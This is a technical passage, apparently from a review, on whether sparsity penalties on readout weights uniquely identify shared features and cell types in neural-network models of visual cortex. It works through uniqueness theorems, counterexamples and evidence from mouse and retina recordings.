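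Suppose there are as many kernels as types, and no two types have the same filter up to sign. If we use the types' filters as the kernels, each neuron's penalty is 1 and the total is as low as possible. Any other solution with the same total must also include every type's filter, up to sign, and since there are only as many kernels as types, it can have no others. The kernels are therefore fixed apart from their order and signs, and because no two are the same up to sign, each neuron has exactly one nonzero weight.

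The bound uses variances, so it holds for both natural images and white noise, even when the responses of different types are correlated. Scaling the neurons was only a convenience, because a neuron whose response has a standard deviation of 3 has a penalty of at least 3. The argument assumes that the model reproduces the filters exactly. When filters vary within a type, as in the simulation, the argument describes the ideal that training approximates.

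Liu, Wallin and colleagues prove the corresponding theorem for factor analysis. If each test has at most one nonzero loading and every factor has some test that depends on it, only the true loadings minimise the L1 criterion, again up to order and sign. Jennrich had earlier proved that the true loadings minimise it, but had not ruled out other minimisers. The result does not extend to all sparse loadings, because Liu, Wallin and colleagues also give a sparse example, with two nonzero loadings for some tests, that the L1 criterion fails to recover.

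Bach and colleagues obtain the same lower bound for dictionary learning, but with no limit on the number of kernels. The optimal solution then makes every data item its own dictionary element. In the simulation, each of the 1,000 varied neurons would get its own kernel. Every readout would be perfectly sparse, and the labels would be useless for finding types. The penalty makes each neuron use a single kernel, but neurons share kernels only because there are few of them.

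### Correlated types

With perpendicular filters, rotating the kernels does not change the L2 penalty. When the types' responses are correlated, the penalty is lowest for kernels that match neither type. Suppose there are equal numbers of two types of neuron, and the two types' responses to white noise have a correlation of 0.6. The table compares three pairs of unit-length kernels that all span the same plane and allow perfect predictions.

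| Kernels | Weights of a type 1 neuron | L1 cost | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The types' own filters | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The pair with the lowest L2 cost | 0.94, 0.16 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| The types' average and difference | 0.89, 0.45 | 1.34 | 1 |

The L2 penalty makes the kernels less similar than the types are, reducing the kernels' correlation to 0.33, so each neuron has to use some of both kernels. The weights are still fairly easy to read in this example, but if the types have a correlation of 0.9, the weights become 0.80 and 0.28.

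The last row is what principal component analysis would give. This method picks perpendicular directions in order of how much variance they capture. According to *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011), dictionary learning without the sparsity penalty has the same solution. Principal component analysis resolves the mathematical ambiguity by giving a definite set of kernels. But every neuron uses both kernels, and a neuron's type shows up only in the sign of its second weight.

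### Why the features need a fixed scale

The proof depended on every feature having a variance of 1. Without a constraint like this, making the kernels 10 times larger and the weights 10 times smaller would cut each neuron's L1 penalty from 1 to 0.1 without changing the predictions. Training could keep rescaling this way indefinitely, so the penalised objective would have no minimum.

If kernel length were not fixed, the penalty would also no longer determine the basis. Kernels at 45 degrees to the types have a penalty of 1.41 per neuron at length 1 but only 0.14 at length 10, which is lower than the penalty for the correct kernels at length 1. Lengthening the kernels brings the penalty for any basis as close to zero as we like, so no basis has the lowest penalty.

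The normalisation that Klindt and colleagues use prevents this. Lachapelle and colleagues suggest preventing it with batch or layer normalisation, two standard operations that rescale a network's features. Dictionary learning usually limits each dictionary element to a length of at most 1. An upper limit is enough because the penalty on the weights already favours making each element as long as possible.

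Another solution is to penalise the kernels as well, so that growing them is no longer free. Bach and colleagues show that adding up the squared sizes of the kernels and of their weights gives, once each pair has its cheapest scaling, the same problem as fixing the kernels' length at 1 and penalising only the weights. (For each kernel, the size of its weights here is the sum of their absolute values over all the neurons.)

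The factorised readout leaves a second scale undetermined, because doubling a neuron's spatial mask and halving its feature weights doesn't change the prediction either. Klindt and colleagues penalise both parts. At the scaling that minimises their total, the two penalties are equal, and the total is proportional to the square root of the mask's L1 norm times the feature weights' L1 norm. For a given mask shape, this total is still lowest when the feature weights are one-hot. Ecker and colleagues instead put the L1 penalty on the products of the mask and feature weights. The rescaling cancels in these products, so it doesn't change the penalty.

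### Shorter lists, a preferred basis and less overfitting

Besides selecting a basis, the penalty produces readouts with fewer terms to read, and it can reduce overfitting, which is when a model fits noise in its training data. Each of these three benefits can occur without the others.

An L1 penalty can shorten the list of terms even when the features are fixed in advance and nothing selects a basis. Lachapelle and colleagues also trained sparse classifiers to recognise new categories of photographs from at most 25 examples, with about 16,000 features available. Moderately sparse classifiers were about as accurate as dense ones but used only a fraction of the features. The experiment doesn't show whether those were the right features, because the photographs have no list of true factors to compare them with.

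The evidence on overfitting is strongest when there are many irrelevant features. Ng trained logistic regression on 100 examples in which only one feature mattered, and added up to about 1,000 others that didn't. The error stayed low with an L1 penalty, but with an L2 penalty it rose quickly towards 50%, which is no better than guessing. Ng also proved that, with an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For any method unaffected by rotating its inputs, it grows at least linearly on some problems.

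The L1 penalty is sensitive to rotation, which explains both its advantage in Ng's experiment and its ability to select a basis. But Ng's features were given in advance, in a basis where one feature was enough, so the experiment doesn't show how to find such a basis. Lachapelle and colleagues separate the two effects. Limiting the number of features a readout may use reduces overfitting whether or not the features are mixed. If they are mixed, however, the best readout may need more features than the limit allows, which causes an error that no amount of data can remove.

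The penalty can also select a basis without improving accuracy. With unlimited data there is no overfitting to prevent, but the kernels still have equal error, and even a very weak L1 penalty chooses among them.

This makes the strength of the penalty hard to choose. The usual method is to try several strengths and keep the one that predicts held-out data best, but Lachapelle and colleagues point out that this score doesn't show whether the features match the true factors. In their experiments on 3D shapes, the L1 version did well only at some strengths, and they could tell which ones because they knew the true factors, which are unknown for recordings from a mouse.

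### What a one-hot readout makes legible

If a neuron's weights are (0, 0.9), we can see that it uses feature 2 and ignores feature 1, and we can group it with the other neurons that use feature 2. We don't need to know anything about the feature to do this, so sorting the 1,000 simulated neurons into two types didn't require interpreting the kernels.

The number 2 is arbitrary, though. Liu, Wallin and colleagues count $2^K K!$ equivalent solutions with $K$ factors, because the factors can be put in any order and each can take either sign. Two features therefore have eight equivalent versions. Labels can be compared between neurons in one trained model, but comparing them between two models requires first matching the models' features.

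The weights also don't show what feature 2 responds to, and its number is only its position in a list. In the linear simulation we can easily find out, because each feature comes from a single kernel, which we can print as a small picture and compare with the filters that generated the data. We can't do this for a feature at the end of a core with several layers, because it depends on all the kernels and nonlinear functions before it.

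Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes a similar separation for sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rebuild another network's activity from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. The accuracy of the sparse description is a separate question from whether a feature has a coherent meaning and whether the network relies on it. Checking the meaning requires looking at the inputs that activate the feature most and at counterexamples, while testing reliance requires changing the feature and measuring the effect. For the neuroscience models, a good fit with one-hot weights gives an accurate description and a way to group the neurons, but the meaning of each group's feature still has to be worked out.

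## When is the sparse solution unique, and when does it mislead?

One-hot neurons are the easy case, because each neuron's filter is one of the kernels. If neurons combine several features, an L1 penalty can pick the wrong ones, as the counterexample from Liu, Wallin and colleagues shows. Several theorems prove that sparsity still determines the features in many such cases, but most of them measure sparsity by the number of nonzero weights instead of the L1 norm, so a weight of 0.01 counts as much as a weight of 2.

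### Neurons that combine a few features

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved uniqueness for a product of matrices, $Y = AX$, which is our earlier product $VW$ in different notation. For our models, each column of $Y$ is one neuron's effective filter, the columns of $A$ are the $n$ kernels, and each column of $X$ contains one neuron's feature weights. The theorem assumes that the filters are known exactly and that $A$ is square and invertible. Kernels of 289 pixels form a tall matrix, but once we know the subspace, we can describe every filter by $n$ coordinates within it, which makes the matrix square. This step doesn't change the weights, as Cohen and Gillis point out in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018), though it assumes that there is no noise.

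The weights in $X$ are random. Each neuron uses each feature independently with probability $\theta$, and a nonzero weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. On average, a neuron uses at least one feature and at most some fixed fraction of them. If the number of neurons exceeds a constant times $n \log n$, then with high probability any other factorisation $Y = A'X'$ either has the same features, apart from order and scale, or contains a feature with more nonzero weights than any feature in $X$.

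Each row of $X$ contains one feature's weights across all the neurons. In any other factorisation, the rows of $X'$ are weighted sums of the rows of $X$. The proof therefore depends on whether a weighted sum of several rows can have as few nonzeros as a single row.

With 1,000 neurons and $\theta = 0.05$, each feature has about 50 nonzero weights. For any two features, about 95 neurons use exactly one and only two or three use both. Weights can cancel only at neurons that use both, so every mixture of the two rows has at least about 95 nonzeros. Rows in larger mixtures overlap more, but Spielman and colleagues show that exact cancellations are too rare to make these mixtures as sparse as the true rows. With high probability, every true row has at most 10/9 of the expected 50 nonzeros and every mixture has more than 11/9, so the sparsest rows are the true ones.

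### How many neurons does it take?

If neurons use about one feature each, no method can recover all $n$ features from many fewer than $n \log n$ neurons, because every feature has to appear in at least one neuron. With 48 equally common features and one feature per neuron, it takes 214 neurons on average for every feature to appear. The largest mouse scan in the 2017 paper by Klindt and colleagues had 103 neurons, which under these assumptions would miss five or six features.

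Earlier guarantees needed far more neurons. One required $k+1$ neurons for every possible set of $k$ features, which for 48 features and two per neuron means three neurons for each of 1,128 pairs. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gave a guarantee with weaker assumptions about the competing solution, but it needs even more neurons. Cohen and Gillis reduced the number to the order of $n^3/(n-k)^2$, as long as, for each feature, the neurons that don't use it are varied enough.

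| Result | Kind of guarantee | Neurons for 48 features, two per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer | Certain, for specially chosen weights | 2,544,768 |
| Earlier bound | Certain, if no accidental alignments occur | 3,384 |
| Spielman and colleagues | Highly probable, for random weights | 186 times a constant |
| Cohen and Gillis | Certain, for well-spread neurons | 52 times a constant |

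The last bound depends heavily on sparsity, and would rise from 52 to 110,592 times the constant if every neuron used 47 of the 48 features. This increase isn't an artefact of the proof, because Cohen and Gillis describe how to build a population of 105,984 such neurons that two different sets of kernels explain equally sparsely.

Their smallest example has three features and nine neurons, three for each pair of features. Two different sets of kernels can describe all nine neurons using only two features per neuron, which disproves an earlier published theorem. This ambiguity has probability zero if the neurons' weights are random, and adding a tenth neuron to any of the three pairs would remove it.

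For one-hot neurons, Hillar and Sommer's result requires only one neuron per feature. But as we saw, any set of neurons has a one-hot description if each neuron gets its own kernel. The theorems identify the correct features if the true weights are sparse, and a sparse fit supports that assumption only when there are many more neurons than kernels.

Jin, Bing and Zhang (2021), in *Unique sparse decomposition of low rank matrices*, work with tall matrices directly and recover the kernels one at a time. They look for the direction with the largest sum of fourth powers, which favours sparse lists. For example, (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have about the same sum of squares, but their fourth powers add up to 1 and about 0.5. Minimising the L1 total, which also favours sparse lists, would fail here because a direction perpendicular to the whole subspace gives zero for every neuron. They prove that,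 apart from these perpendicular directions, every local solution is a true kernel, up to sign. The proof assumes that the kernels are perpendicular to one another, that data are unlimited, and that neurons use at most a sixth of the features on average.

### Features from a deep core

These theorems start from filters, so they apply to linear models. Lachapelle and colleagues proved a theorem for features that come from a core of any depth, so it is the closest formal match to the neuroscience models. Tasks take the place of neurons, and each task has its own linear readout from the shared features.

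Suppose the true core has $m$ features and we train another core with $m$ features. If the new model reproduces every neuron's responses exactly, and its readouts use no more features on average than the true readouts, then its features match the true ones except for order and scale. This holds even if the features are correlated. The theorem assumes infinitely many neurons and unlimited data for each. Its readouts have no spatial masks, so it doesn't address how to find the location of each neuron's receptive field.

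A perfect fit recovers the features up to mixing by an invertible matrix if the features vary enough between images and the weights vary enough between neurons. Removing the mixing requires two more assumptions.

One condition for uniqueness is that neurons that use the same features must use them in varying proportions. Lachapelle and colleagues use an example of three groups of neurons with fixed weights to show what can go wrong.

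| Group | True weights | Weights after mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 2 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 4, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 4, 4 |

Every neuron uses two features both before and after the mixing, so we can't distinguish the true features from the mixed ones by counting nonzero weights. The zeros on the right exist only because the fixed weights cancel exactly. A neuron with true weights (1, 2, 0) would have weights (1, 1, 5) after the same mixing, so with a few neurons like that, the true features would have fewer nonzero weights than the mixed ones.

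This condition complicates the search for cell types. If all neurons of a type have the same weights, and the type uses two or more features, the theorem's guarantee no longer holds. Differences in the neurons' overall strength don't help, because the proportions of their weights are still fixed. Types that use one feature each do satisfy the condition.

The other assumption is that, for any two features, some neurons use the first without the second and others use the second without the first. Neurons that use features {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} meet this condition, but neurons that use {1, 2} and {3} do not, because no neuron uses feature 2 without feature 1.

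The proof uses the same idea as the one for $Y = AX$. After mixing, a neuron's weight on each new feature is a fixed blend of its true weights. If the proportions of the true weights vary enough from neuron to neuron, the blend never cancels, so a neuron uses the new feature whenever it uses any true feature in the blend. Because the mixing is invertible, we can pair each new feature with a different true feature from its blend. At least as many neurons then use the new feature as used its partner. If the blend includes another true feature, some neurons use that one without the partner, which raises the total number of nonzero weights. So in a solution with the fewest nonzero weights, each new feature's blend contains only one true feature.

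Lachapelle and colleagues also give an upper bound on the probability that the co-occurrence condition fails when each neuron selects features independently. With 48 features and an average of one per neuron, the bound is about 8% for 500 neurons and less than 0.001% for 1,000 neurons. For 103 neurons it exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative. Real features might also tend to occur together, which would make failure more likely than the bound suggests.

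When each readout has a single nonzero weight, the argument is simpler and doesn't need varying proportions. Layne, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsity regularization via tree-structured environments for disentangled representations*, use this case to study how readouts change between related cell types. They penalise the number of weights that change from one cell type to its close relatives. If each change affects one feature, and every feature changes somewhere, reordering and rescaling the features are the only transformations that don't raise the count.

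They tested this in simulations with five hidden features, scoring the match between learned and true features from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.98 when one weight changed at a time and 0.52 when none changed, which left no changes for the penalty to act on. The score fell gradually as more weights changed at once.

### The test on 3D shapes

In the 3D shapes experiments by Lachapelle and colleagues, six factors varied between images: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Each task used each factor with probability one half and provided only 50 images, but training kept generating new tasks.

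They scored a core by pairing each learned feature with a factor and averaging the absolute correlations, using the pairing that gave the highest average. A score of 1 means that the features match the factors up to order and scale.

| Readout penalty | Correlation setting for the factors | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.63 |
| L1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| L1 | 0.9 | 0.96 |
| L2 | 0.9 | 0.79 |

The 0.79 overstates how well the L2 version separates the factors, because when factors are correlated, a feature that mixes several of them still correlates with each one. Lachapelle and colleagues also changed one factor at a time in the image and watched how the learned features responded. With the L2 version, they couldn't identify a dominant feature for most factors, except perhaps the colours.

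The same experiments used independent component analysis to look for independent mixtures of the L2 features. Correlated factors violate its central assumption of independence, whereas the L1 method relies on sparse weights.

In the experiment with photographs from the miniImageNet benchmark, the classifiers lost no accuracy at about 30% sparsity, and different tasks reused many of the same features. The theory assumes this kind of sharing, but the theorem doesn't directly cover the training method used in that experiment.

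### Features that always occur together

If every neuron that uses feature 1 or feature 2 uses both, each of these neurons needs two features however we mix the pair. We can use the data to separate the pair from the other features, but not to separate the two from each other.

*Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien, 2022) studies this kind of partial result for hidden factors that change over time. In the paper's example, we can typically separate an object's position from the positions of other objects, but we can't determine which two axes to measure it along. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that a similar theorem holds for sparse readouts.

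The problem can also affect only one of the two features. Suppose some neurons use an edge feature alone and others use edge and brightness together, but none uses brightness alone. We can then replace the brightness feature with brightness plus any multiple of the edge feature and adjust the edge weights to compensate, without any neuron using more features than before. The edge feature is fixed, because adding brightness to it would give the edge-only neurons a second nonzero weight.

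In another experiment on 3D shapes, Lachapelle and colleagues had each task use one of three fixed pairs of factors. The L1 version's score dropped but stayed reasonably high. The score can be high even when the two factors in a pair are mixed, so this doesn't show that the L1 version separated them. For example, rotating two uncorrelated features of equal variance by a random angle gives an average score of 0.90 and never less than 0.71. When every task used all six factors, the L1 version did poorly, and the L2 version beat it.

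Counting gives the same result for every mixture of the pair, but an L1 penalty generally doesn't. The mixture with the lowest penalty depends on how the weights are distributed. The table gives the average L1 penalty per neuron for two uncorrelated features with independent weights.

| Distribution of each weight | True features | Features rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace: many small weights, a few large | 2.00 | 2.12 |
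| Gaussian | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

With Laplace weights, the penalty favours the true features even though no weight is exactly zero. In experiments by Lachapelle and colleagues, the L1 version did about as well when the weights for all six factors were drawn from a Laplace distribution as when they were truly sparse. With uniform weights, the penalty favours the wrong features, and the fit would not reveal the error.

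### Neurons spread evenly around a circle

With Gaussian weights, the penalty has no preference at all, and the reason is easiest to see with filters of equal length. Suppose the neurons' filters lie in a plane, have length 1 and point evenly in all directions, so there are no types to find. A neuron at angle $t$ from the first of two perpendicular kernels has an L1 cost of $|\cos t| + |\sin t|$. The average over all directions is

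$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}\big(|\cos t|+|\sin t|\big)\,dt = \frac{4}{\pi} \approx 1.27$$

Rotating the kernels changes which neurons have a low penalty and which have a high one, but the average penalty stays at 1.27. The average rises if the kernels aren't perpendicular. The penalty therefore makes the kernels perpendicular but does not determine their direction.

Training still returns a definite pair of kernels. In a random sample of 1,000 such neurons, the average cost at each rotation typically differs from 1.27 by about 0.004, so the direction depends on chance gaps and clumps in the sample and on the starting point.

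The readouts would also look partly interpretable. If the penalty shrinks every weight by 0.1, stopping at zero, about 13% of the neurons become one-hot because their filters happen to lie within six degrees of a kernel. We could label these neurons "type 1" and "type 2", but the labels would depend entirely on where the axes fell. Finding some one-hot neurons is therefore weak evidence for types. Stronger evidence would be many neurons clustered around the kernels and few in between.

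### Three types and two features

A population can also have clear types that the penalty misses because the core has too few features. Suppose there are three equally common types, with filters of length 1 at 0, 60 and 120 degrees in a plane. Two kernels can reproduce all three filters exactly, so adding a third would not improve the fit to the data.

The table compares two pairs of kernels, assuming white-noise images.

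| | Kernels at 0° and 60° | Kernels at 0° and 90° |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the 0° type | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Weights of the 60° type | 0, 1 | 0.50, 0.87 |
| Weights of the 120° type | −1, 1 | −0.50, 0.87 |
| Total L1 cost | 4.00 | 3.73 |
| Nonzero weights | 4 | 5 |

The kernels at 0 and 90 degrees have the lowest L1 penalty of any pair, but no neuron computes the filter at 90 degrees, which points halfway between the filters of the other two types. Someone reading the weights would conclude that those two types share a main feature and differ in the sign of a secondary one. Because the prediction is perfect and the weights are fairly simple, we couldn't tell from either that the main feature doesn't match any neuron type.

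By symmetry, two other pairs have the same L1 penalty, and in each a different type has one-hot weights. Counting nonzero weights works better, because the count is lower for kernels that match two of the types. But the count doesn't determine which two, and the third type then looks like a combination of the others.

With three kernels, each type can have its own kernel, and the total L1 norm falls to 3.00. The kernels no longer form a basis, since a basis for a plane has only two vectors, but Hillar and Sommer prove that sparse descriptions can still be unique.

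Adding spare features can create duplicates, and splitting the neurons of one type between two copies of a feature doesn't raise the L1 penalty. In *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023) argue that sparse readouts are sufficient when the true number of features is known but often fail when it isn't. They add a second penalty that is lower when the total weight across all tasks is concentrated on fewer features.

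That penalty is the entropy of the features' shares of the total weight. If two copies of an edge feature each have a quarter of the weight and a brightness feature has the other half, the entropy is 1.04. Moving all the edge neurons to one copy reduces it to 0.69. Fumero and colleagues prove a uniqueness result for models that are both sparse and free of duplicates, but they say that real data probably violate its assumptions and that a single set of true factors may not even be well defined for such data.

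### From counting weights to training a network

Minimising the number of nonzero weights is impractical in a large network because the count doesn't change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent has no useful gradient to follow. Practical methods minimise the L1 penalty instead. The weights that minimise one may not minimise the other, as the example of the three types showed, and this can happen even when the number of features is right.

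Suppose there are two perpendicular features and 24 neurons. Four neurons are one-hot, two for each feature. The other 20 use both features in nearly equal amounts, half with the same sign and half with opposite signs, and no two in exactly the same proportion. The true features give 44 nonzero weights and any other pair of kernels gives at least 45, so minimizing the number of nonzero weights recovers the true features. But if the 20 neurons all lie within five degrees of a diagonal, the total L1 norm of the weights is 32.2 for the true features and 26.5 for kernels along the diagonals, so minimizing the L1 norm does not recover the true features.

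The true features are still a local minimum of the L1 cost in this example, so any small change to the kernels raises the cost. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in $\ell_1$-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, also give a case where the true dictionary is a local minimum but not the lowest one. The common practice of training several times from random starting points and keeping the run with the lowest cost can therefore select the wrong features.

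Wang and colleagues propose looking at the shape of the minimum instead. At a *sharp* minimum, the objective function rises at least in proportion to the distance from the minimum, as it does at the corner that one-hot neurons create. With many neurons spread smoothly around the diagonals, the false minimum in our example would be rounded. They prove that, under certain conditions on the weights, the true dictionary is the only sharp minimum, and they give a test for sharpness that slightly perturbs a solution.

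Spielman and colleagues give an algorithm that finds one feature's weights at a time by minimizing L1 instead of counting nonzero weights. Its guarantee requires on the order of $n^2 \log^2 n$ neurons, about 34,500 for 48 features, compared with 186 for uniqueness by counting. (Both numbers leave out a constant.) It also requires that neurons use no more than about $\sqrt{n}$ features each, or seven out of 48, again up to a constant. They prove that the single-column version of the algorithm fails when neurons use many more than that, even though the features may still be unique by counting. Mixtures of many features then have a smaller L1 total than any single feature, because positive and negative weights partly cancel.

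In simulations, a variant of the algorithm did much better than the guarantee. With $5n \log n$ samples, between 10 and 60 features, and up to 10 features per sample, it recovered almost every dictionary. Two widely used alternatives sometimes got stuck at wrong solutions, even with quite sparse weights, noise-free data, and five random starts each.

Training a core by gradient descent is no less prone to getting stuck. Recordings also add noise. Spielman and colleagues list the need for exact data as a limitation of their method. Lachapelle and colleagues allow noisy responses, but their theorem assumes enough data to average the noise away. In a recording of ordinary length, a weight of 0.02 may fit as well as a weight of zero, but the theorems based on the number of nonzero weights treat the two as completely different.

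## Does the method recover known types, and do cortical neurons use few features?

The cell types in mouse visual cortex are unknown, so a barcode from there cannot be checked against them. Klindt and colleagues therefore also tested their method on artificial neurons from VGG-19, an object-recognition network. They chose four of its feature maps at random and treated each as a cell type. Each type had 250 units, which all computed the same function at random positions on a 32 × 32 grid. The fitted model received only images and noisy responses, so the positions and features had to be learned together.

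With about 65,000 images, the model recovered the positions, and the feature weights formed distinct clusters. Labelling each unit by its largest feature weight assigned all 1,000 units to the correct type. These functions were much harder to learn than the linear filters in the earlier simulation with two types. A linear filter followed by a ReLU levelled off at about 20% of the explainable variance.

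The simulation was easier than a real recording in at least two ways. The model's last layer had four features to match the four types, and when Klindt and colleagues raised the number of types to 16, they raised the number of features to 16 as well. These tests therefore don't cover a model with too few or too many features. Simulated neurons of the same type also differed only in position, whereas real neurons of the same type vary in other ways too.

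We also can't tell how much the L1 penalty contributed, because the ReLU after the last convolutional layer already rules out most mixing of features. The alternative readouts handled the units' positions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty on the feature weights.

The retina's established cell types allow a test on real neurons. Nellen and colleagues fitted a network to recordings from marmoset ganglion cells during natural movies. One retina had 145 labelled cells of four types, in groups of 78, 40, 22 and 5. Clustering the feature weights reproduced the labels almost perfectly, even for the group of five. But training included an extra term that pulled the weights into a preset number of clusters. The result therefore shows that feature weights can reflect cell type, but it leaves open whether a sparsity penalty alone would reveal the types.

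### Forty-eight features for a hundred neurons

The 2017 model predicted the mouse recordings better than the best earlier model in all three scans, by 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03 in correlation. Fixing each neuron's position in advance, instead of learning it along with the features, lowered the average correlation from 0.50 to 0.42.

Klindt and colleagues chose the number of features by how well the model predicted held-back images. The scans contained between 55 and 103 neurons, and the best model for each scan had 48 features. If every neuron had used one feature, there would have been about two neurons per feature in the larger scans and one in the smallest. Such groups would be too small to show whether neurons come in types. For these recordings, they report prediction accuracy but no classification of the neurons.

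### Sixteen features at eight orientations

Ecker and colleagues had 6,005 neurons from one mouse, enough to form groups of useful size. They also addressed a problem specific to visual cortex. Two neurons may perform the same computation at different orientations, with one responding to vertical edges and the other to horizontal edges. An ordinary core needs a separate feature for each orientation, so the two neurons would have different barcodes.

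Their core learns each kernel once and applies it in eight versions, rotated in steps of 45 degrees. With 16 kernels, the first layer produces 128 feature maps. A kernel in the next layer has a small grid of weights for each of these maps. To rotate the kernel, the network turns each grid and reassigns it to the correspondingly rotated map. A neuron's readout has 128 feature weights, one for each feature at each orientation.

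The mouse saw 5,400 photographs once each, for training and validation, and another 100 20 times each, for testing. The average correlation between the model's predictions and the neurons' mean responses was 0.47. Ordinary convolutional networks with the same number of layers reached 0.39 to 0.42. Ecker and colleagues tried 8 to 48 features in the last layer and chose 16 because more features improved accuracy only slightly.

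They emphasise that 16 features for 6,005 neurons is a 375-fold reduction. If we count all 128 feature maps, the reduction is 47-fold, still far larger than in the 2017 recordings.

Ecker and colleagues tested whether the features were also useful for neurons that hadn't shaped them. They trained the core without 20% of the neurons, then froze it and fitted only the readouts of the held-out neurons. The correlation for these neurons was 0.46, almost the same as in the full model, so the core had evidently learned something common to neurons in this mouse. But since mixing the features wouldn't change the predictions, this is evidence about the subspace and not about the basis.

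### How sparse were the weights?

Ecker and colleagues measured how much a neuron used each feature by adding up its squared weights over the eight orientations. They divided each sum by the total, so that the 16 shares, which they call energy, added up to one. Most neurons used one to four features. In 63% of neurons, the strongest feature had more than half the energy.

Squaring the weights increases the largest one's share. If a neuron has weights of 2, 1, 1 and 1 on four features, the first has 57% of the energy but only 40% of the total absolute weight. So a neuron can count as dominated by one feature while the others still contribute substantially to its response. Adding over orientations also means that a neuron counted as using a single feature may use several rotated versions of it.

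Even so, 63% is far above chance. If the weight vectors pointed in random directions in 16 dimensions, the strongest feature would have more than half the energy in only about 2% of neurons. But an L1 penalty produces zeros whether or not the neurons favour particular features. As we saw, it can make some neurons one-hot even when their filters are spread evenly around a circle.

### Removing the penalty

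Ecker and colleagues anticipated this objection. They trained a control model with the penalty on the spatial masks but not on the feature weights, and the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.27. They concluded that sparsity was a justified assumption about the data.

The drop is large, but the control had no penalty on the feature weights, so it doesn't separate the effect of sparsity from that of regularisation in general. Each neuron had 128 feature weights and a mask covering 2,304 positions, with at most 5,400 noisy responses to fit them. A model like this could overfit badly even if every neuron really used all 16 features. A better control would put an L2 penalty on the feature weights, which limits overfitting without favouring zeros.

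The control may also have disabled the penalty on the masks. In the original model, as we saw, shrinking a mask and enlarging the feature weights to match didn't change the penalty. In the control, dividing a mask by 10 and multiplying the feature weights by 10 cuts the penalty to a tenth, and Ecker and colleagues mention no limit on the feature weights that would prevent this. Training may not have shrunk the masks as far as it could, but the lower score could partly reflect poorly localised masks.

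Later models make this explanation more plausible. According to Turishcheva and colleagues, the factorised readout doesn't work without an L1 penalty, because the mask needs strong regularisation to settle on a small region. On recordings from seven mice, a newer model with a single learned position per neuron and no penalty on its feature weights predicted responses substantially better than the factorised model. Adding a strong L1 penalty reduced its accuracy to roughly the factorised model's level, but a version that learned a separate penalty strength for each neuron lost no accuracy. So a model can predict well with sparse weights, but it doesn't need them once it has another way to locate each neuron.

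Du and colleagues came close to making the missing comparison. Their shared model of mouse V1 had 320 features in its last layer and already used weight decay, which shrinks weights much as an L2 penalty does. Adding a sparsity penalty to the feature weights made the predictions worse. This doesn't contradict the 2018 result, because their model was trained on about 30,000 images and had less overfitting to prevent. But their result, from the larger dataset, counts against the idea that mouse neurons are naturally sparse in any shared set of features that predicts them well.

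### Is it one to four features, or thirty-two?

Du and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each neuron. Each model kept the shared model's first layer but had its own second layer of 64 features and a sparsity penalty on the readout. These models predicted as accurately as the shared model, explaining 71% of the explainable variance in mice and 56% in monkeys. The penalty left an average of 32 features per neuron in mice and 7 in monkeys. The monkey dataset had only 7,250 images, so the gap between the species may partly reflect the amount of data.

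Thirty-two features per mouse neuron is far more than the one to four that Ecker and colleagues found, but much of the difference probably comes from how features are defined in each model. Du and colleagues' single-neuron models apply a ReLU after the second layer, and the readout adds up the results. Ecker and colleagues' model has a third convolutional layer with no nonlinear function after it, so each of its final features is already a weighted sum of second-layer features.

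Suppose 100 neurons need the same weighted sum of 32 second-layer features. A third layer can compute that sum once, and each neuron's readout then needs only one nonzero weight. Without the third layer, each readout needs 32. The neurons compute the same function in both cases, so the number of features a neuron uses depends on where the core ends. Each neuron in the 2018 model uses few features, which is evidence that many neurons share the same combinations, but those combinations may be complicated.

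The two studies also differ in their data. Du and colleagues had about six times as many images and kept only neurons that responded reliably, which makes it easier to detect small contributions from additional features.

### Do the neurons agree on a feature's sign?

Ecker and colleagues gave a second reason to think the features were more than "an arbitrary basis" for a space in which neurons lie at random. For 11 of the 16 features, more than 90% of the nonzero weights had the same sign.

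The agreement in sign is better evidence than the sparsity of the weights, because the L1 penalty can't produce it. The penalty is the same for a weight of 0.5 as for a weight of −0.5. If the neurons' weights pointed in random directions, about half of the nonzero weights on each feature would be negative, however strong the penalty was, and agreement above 90% among many neurons would be extremely unlikely.

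Whether the shared sign is positive or negative is arbitrary, though, because this model allows us to flip the sign of a feature along with every neuron's weight on it. A feature with 95% positive weights then has 95% negative weights, but the same neurons still share a sign.

The masks complicate the argument slightly, because reversing the signs of one neuron's mask and all of its feature weights also leaves its prediction unchanged. Two neurons with opposite responses to a feature could therefore have feature weights of the same sign, and the opposite signs would be in their masks instead. Ecker and colleagues started all the weights at random values around zero, so there is no obvious reason why training would favour this arrangement. Still, a complete test would compare the signs of the products of mask and feature weights.

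If the agreement is real, it is also evidence about the choice of basis. Suppose the neurons' filters are spread evenly over the quarter circle between two perpendicular kernels, so that every neuron has positive weights on both. If we rotate the kernels by 45 degrees, the predictions stay the same and all the weights on the first kernel stay positive, but half of those on the second become negative, so the agreement is lost.

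However, the neurons in this example have no types, because their filters vary continuously from one kernel to the other. Consistent signs show that the neurons occupy one side of the feature space, which can happen with either types or a continuum. Consistent signs also do not determine a unique basis. If the neurons covered only the middle of the quarter circle, we could rotate both kernels slightly and keep every weight positive.

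The exceptions to the shared signs may also matter. When Ecker and colleagues allowed only positive masks and feature weights, the correlation fell from 0.47 to 0.43. Because they restricted both at once, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the feature weights.

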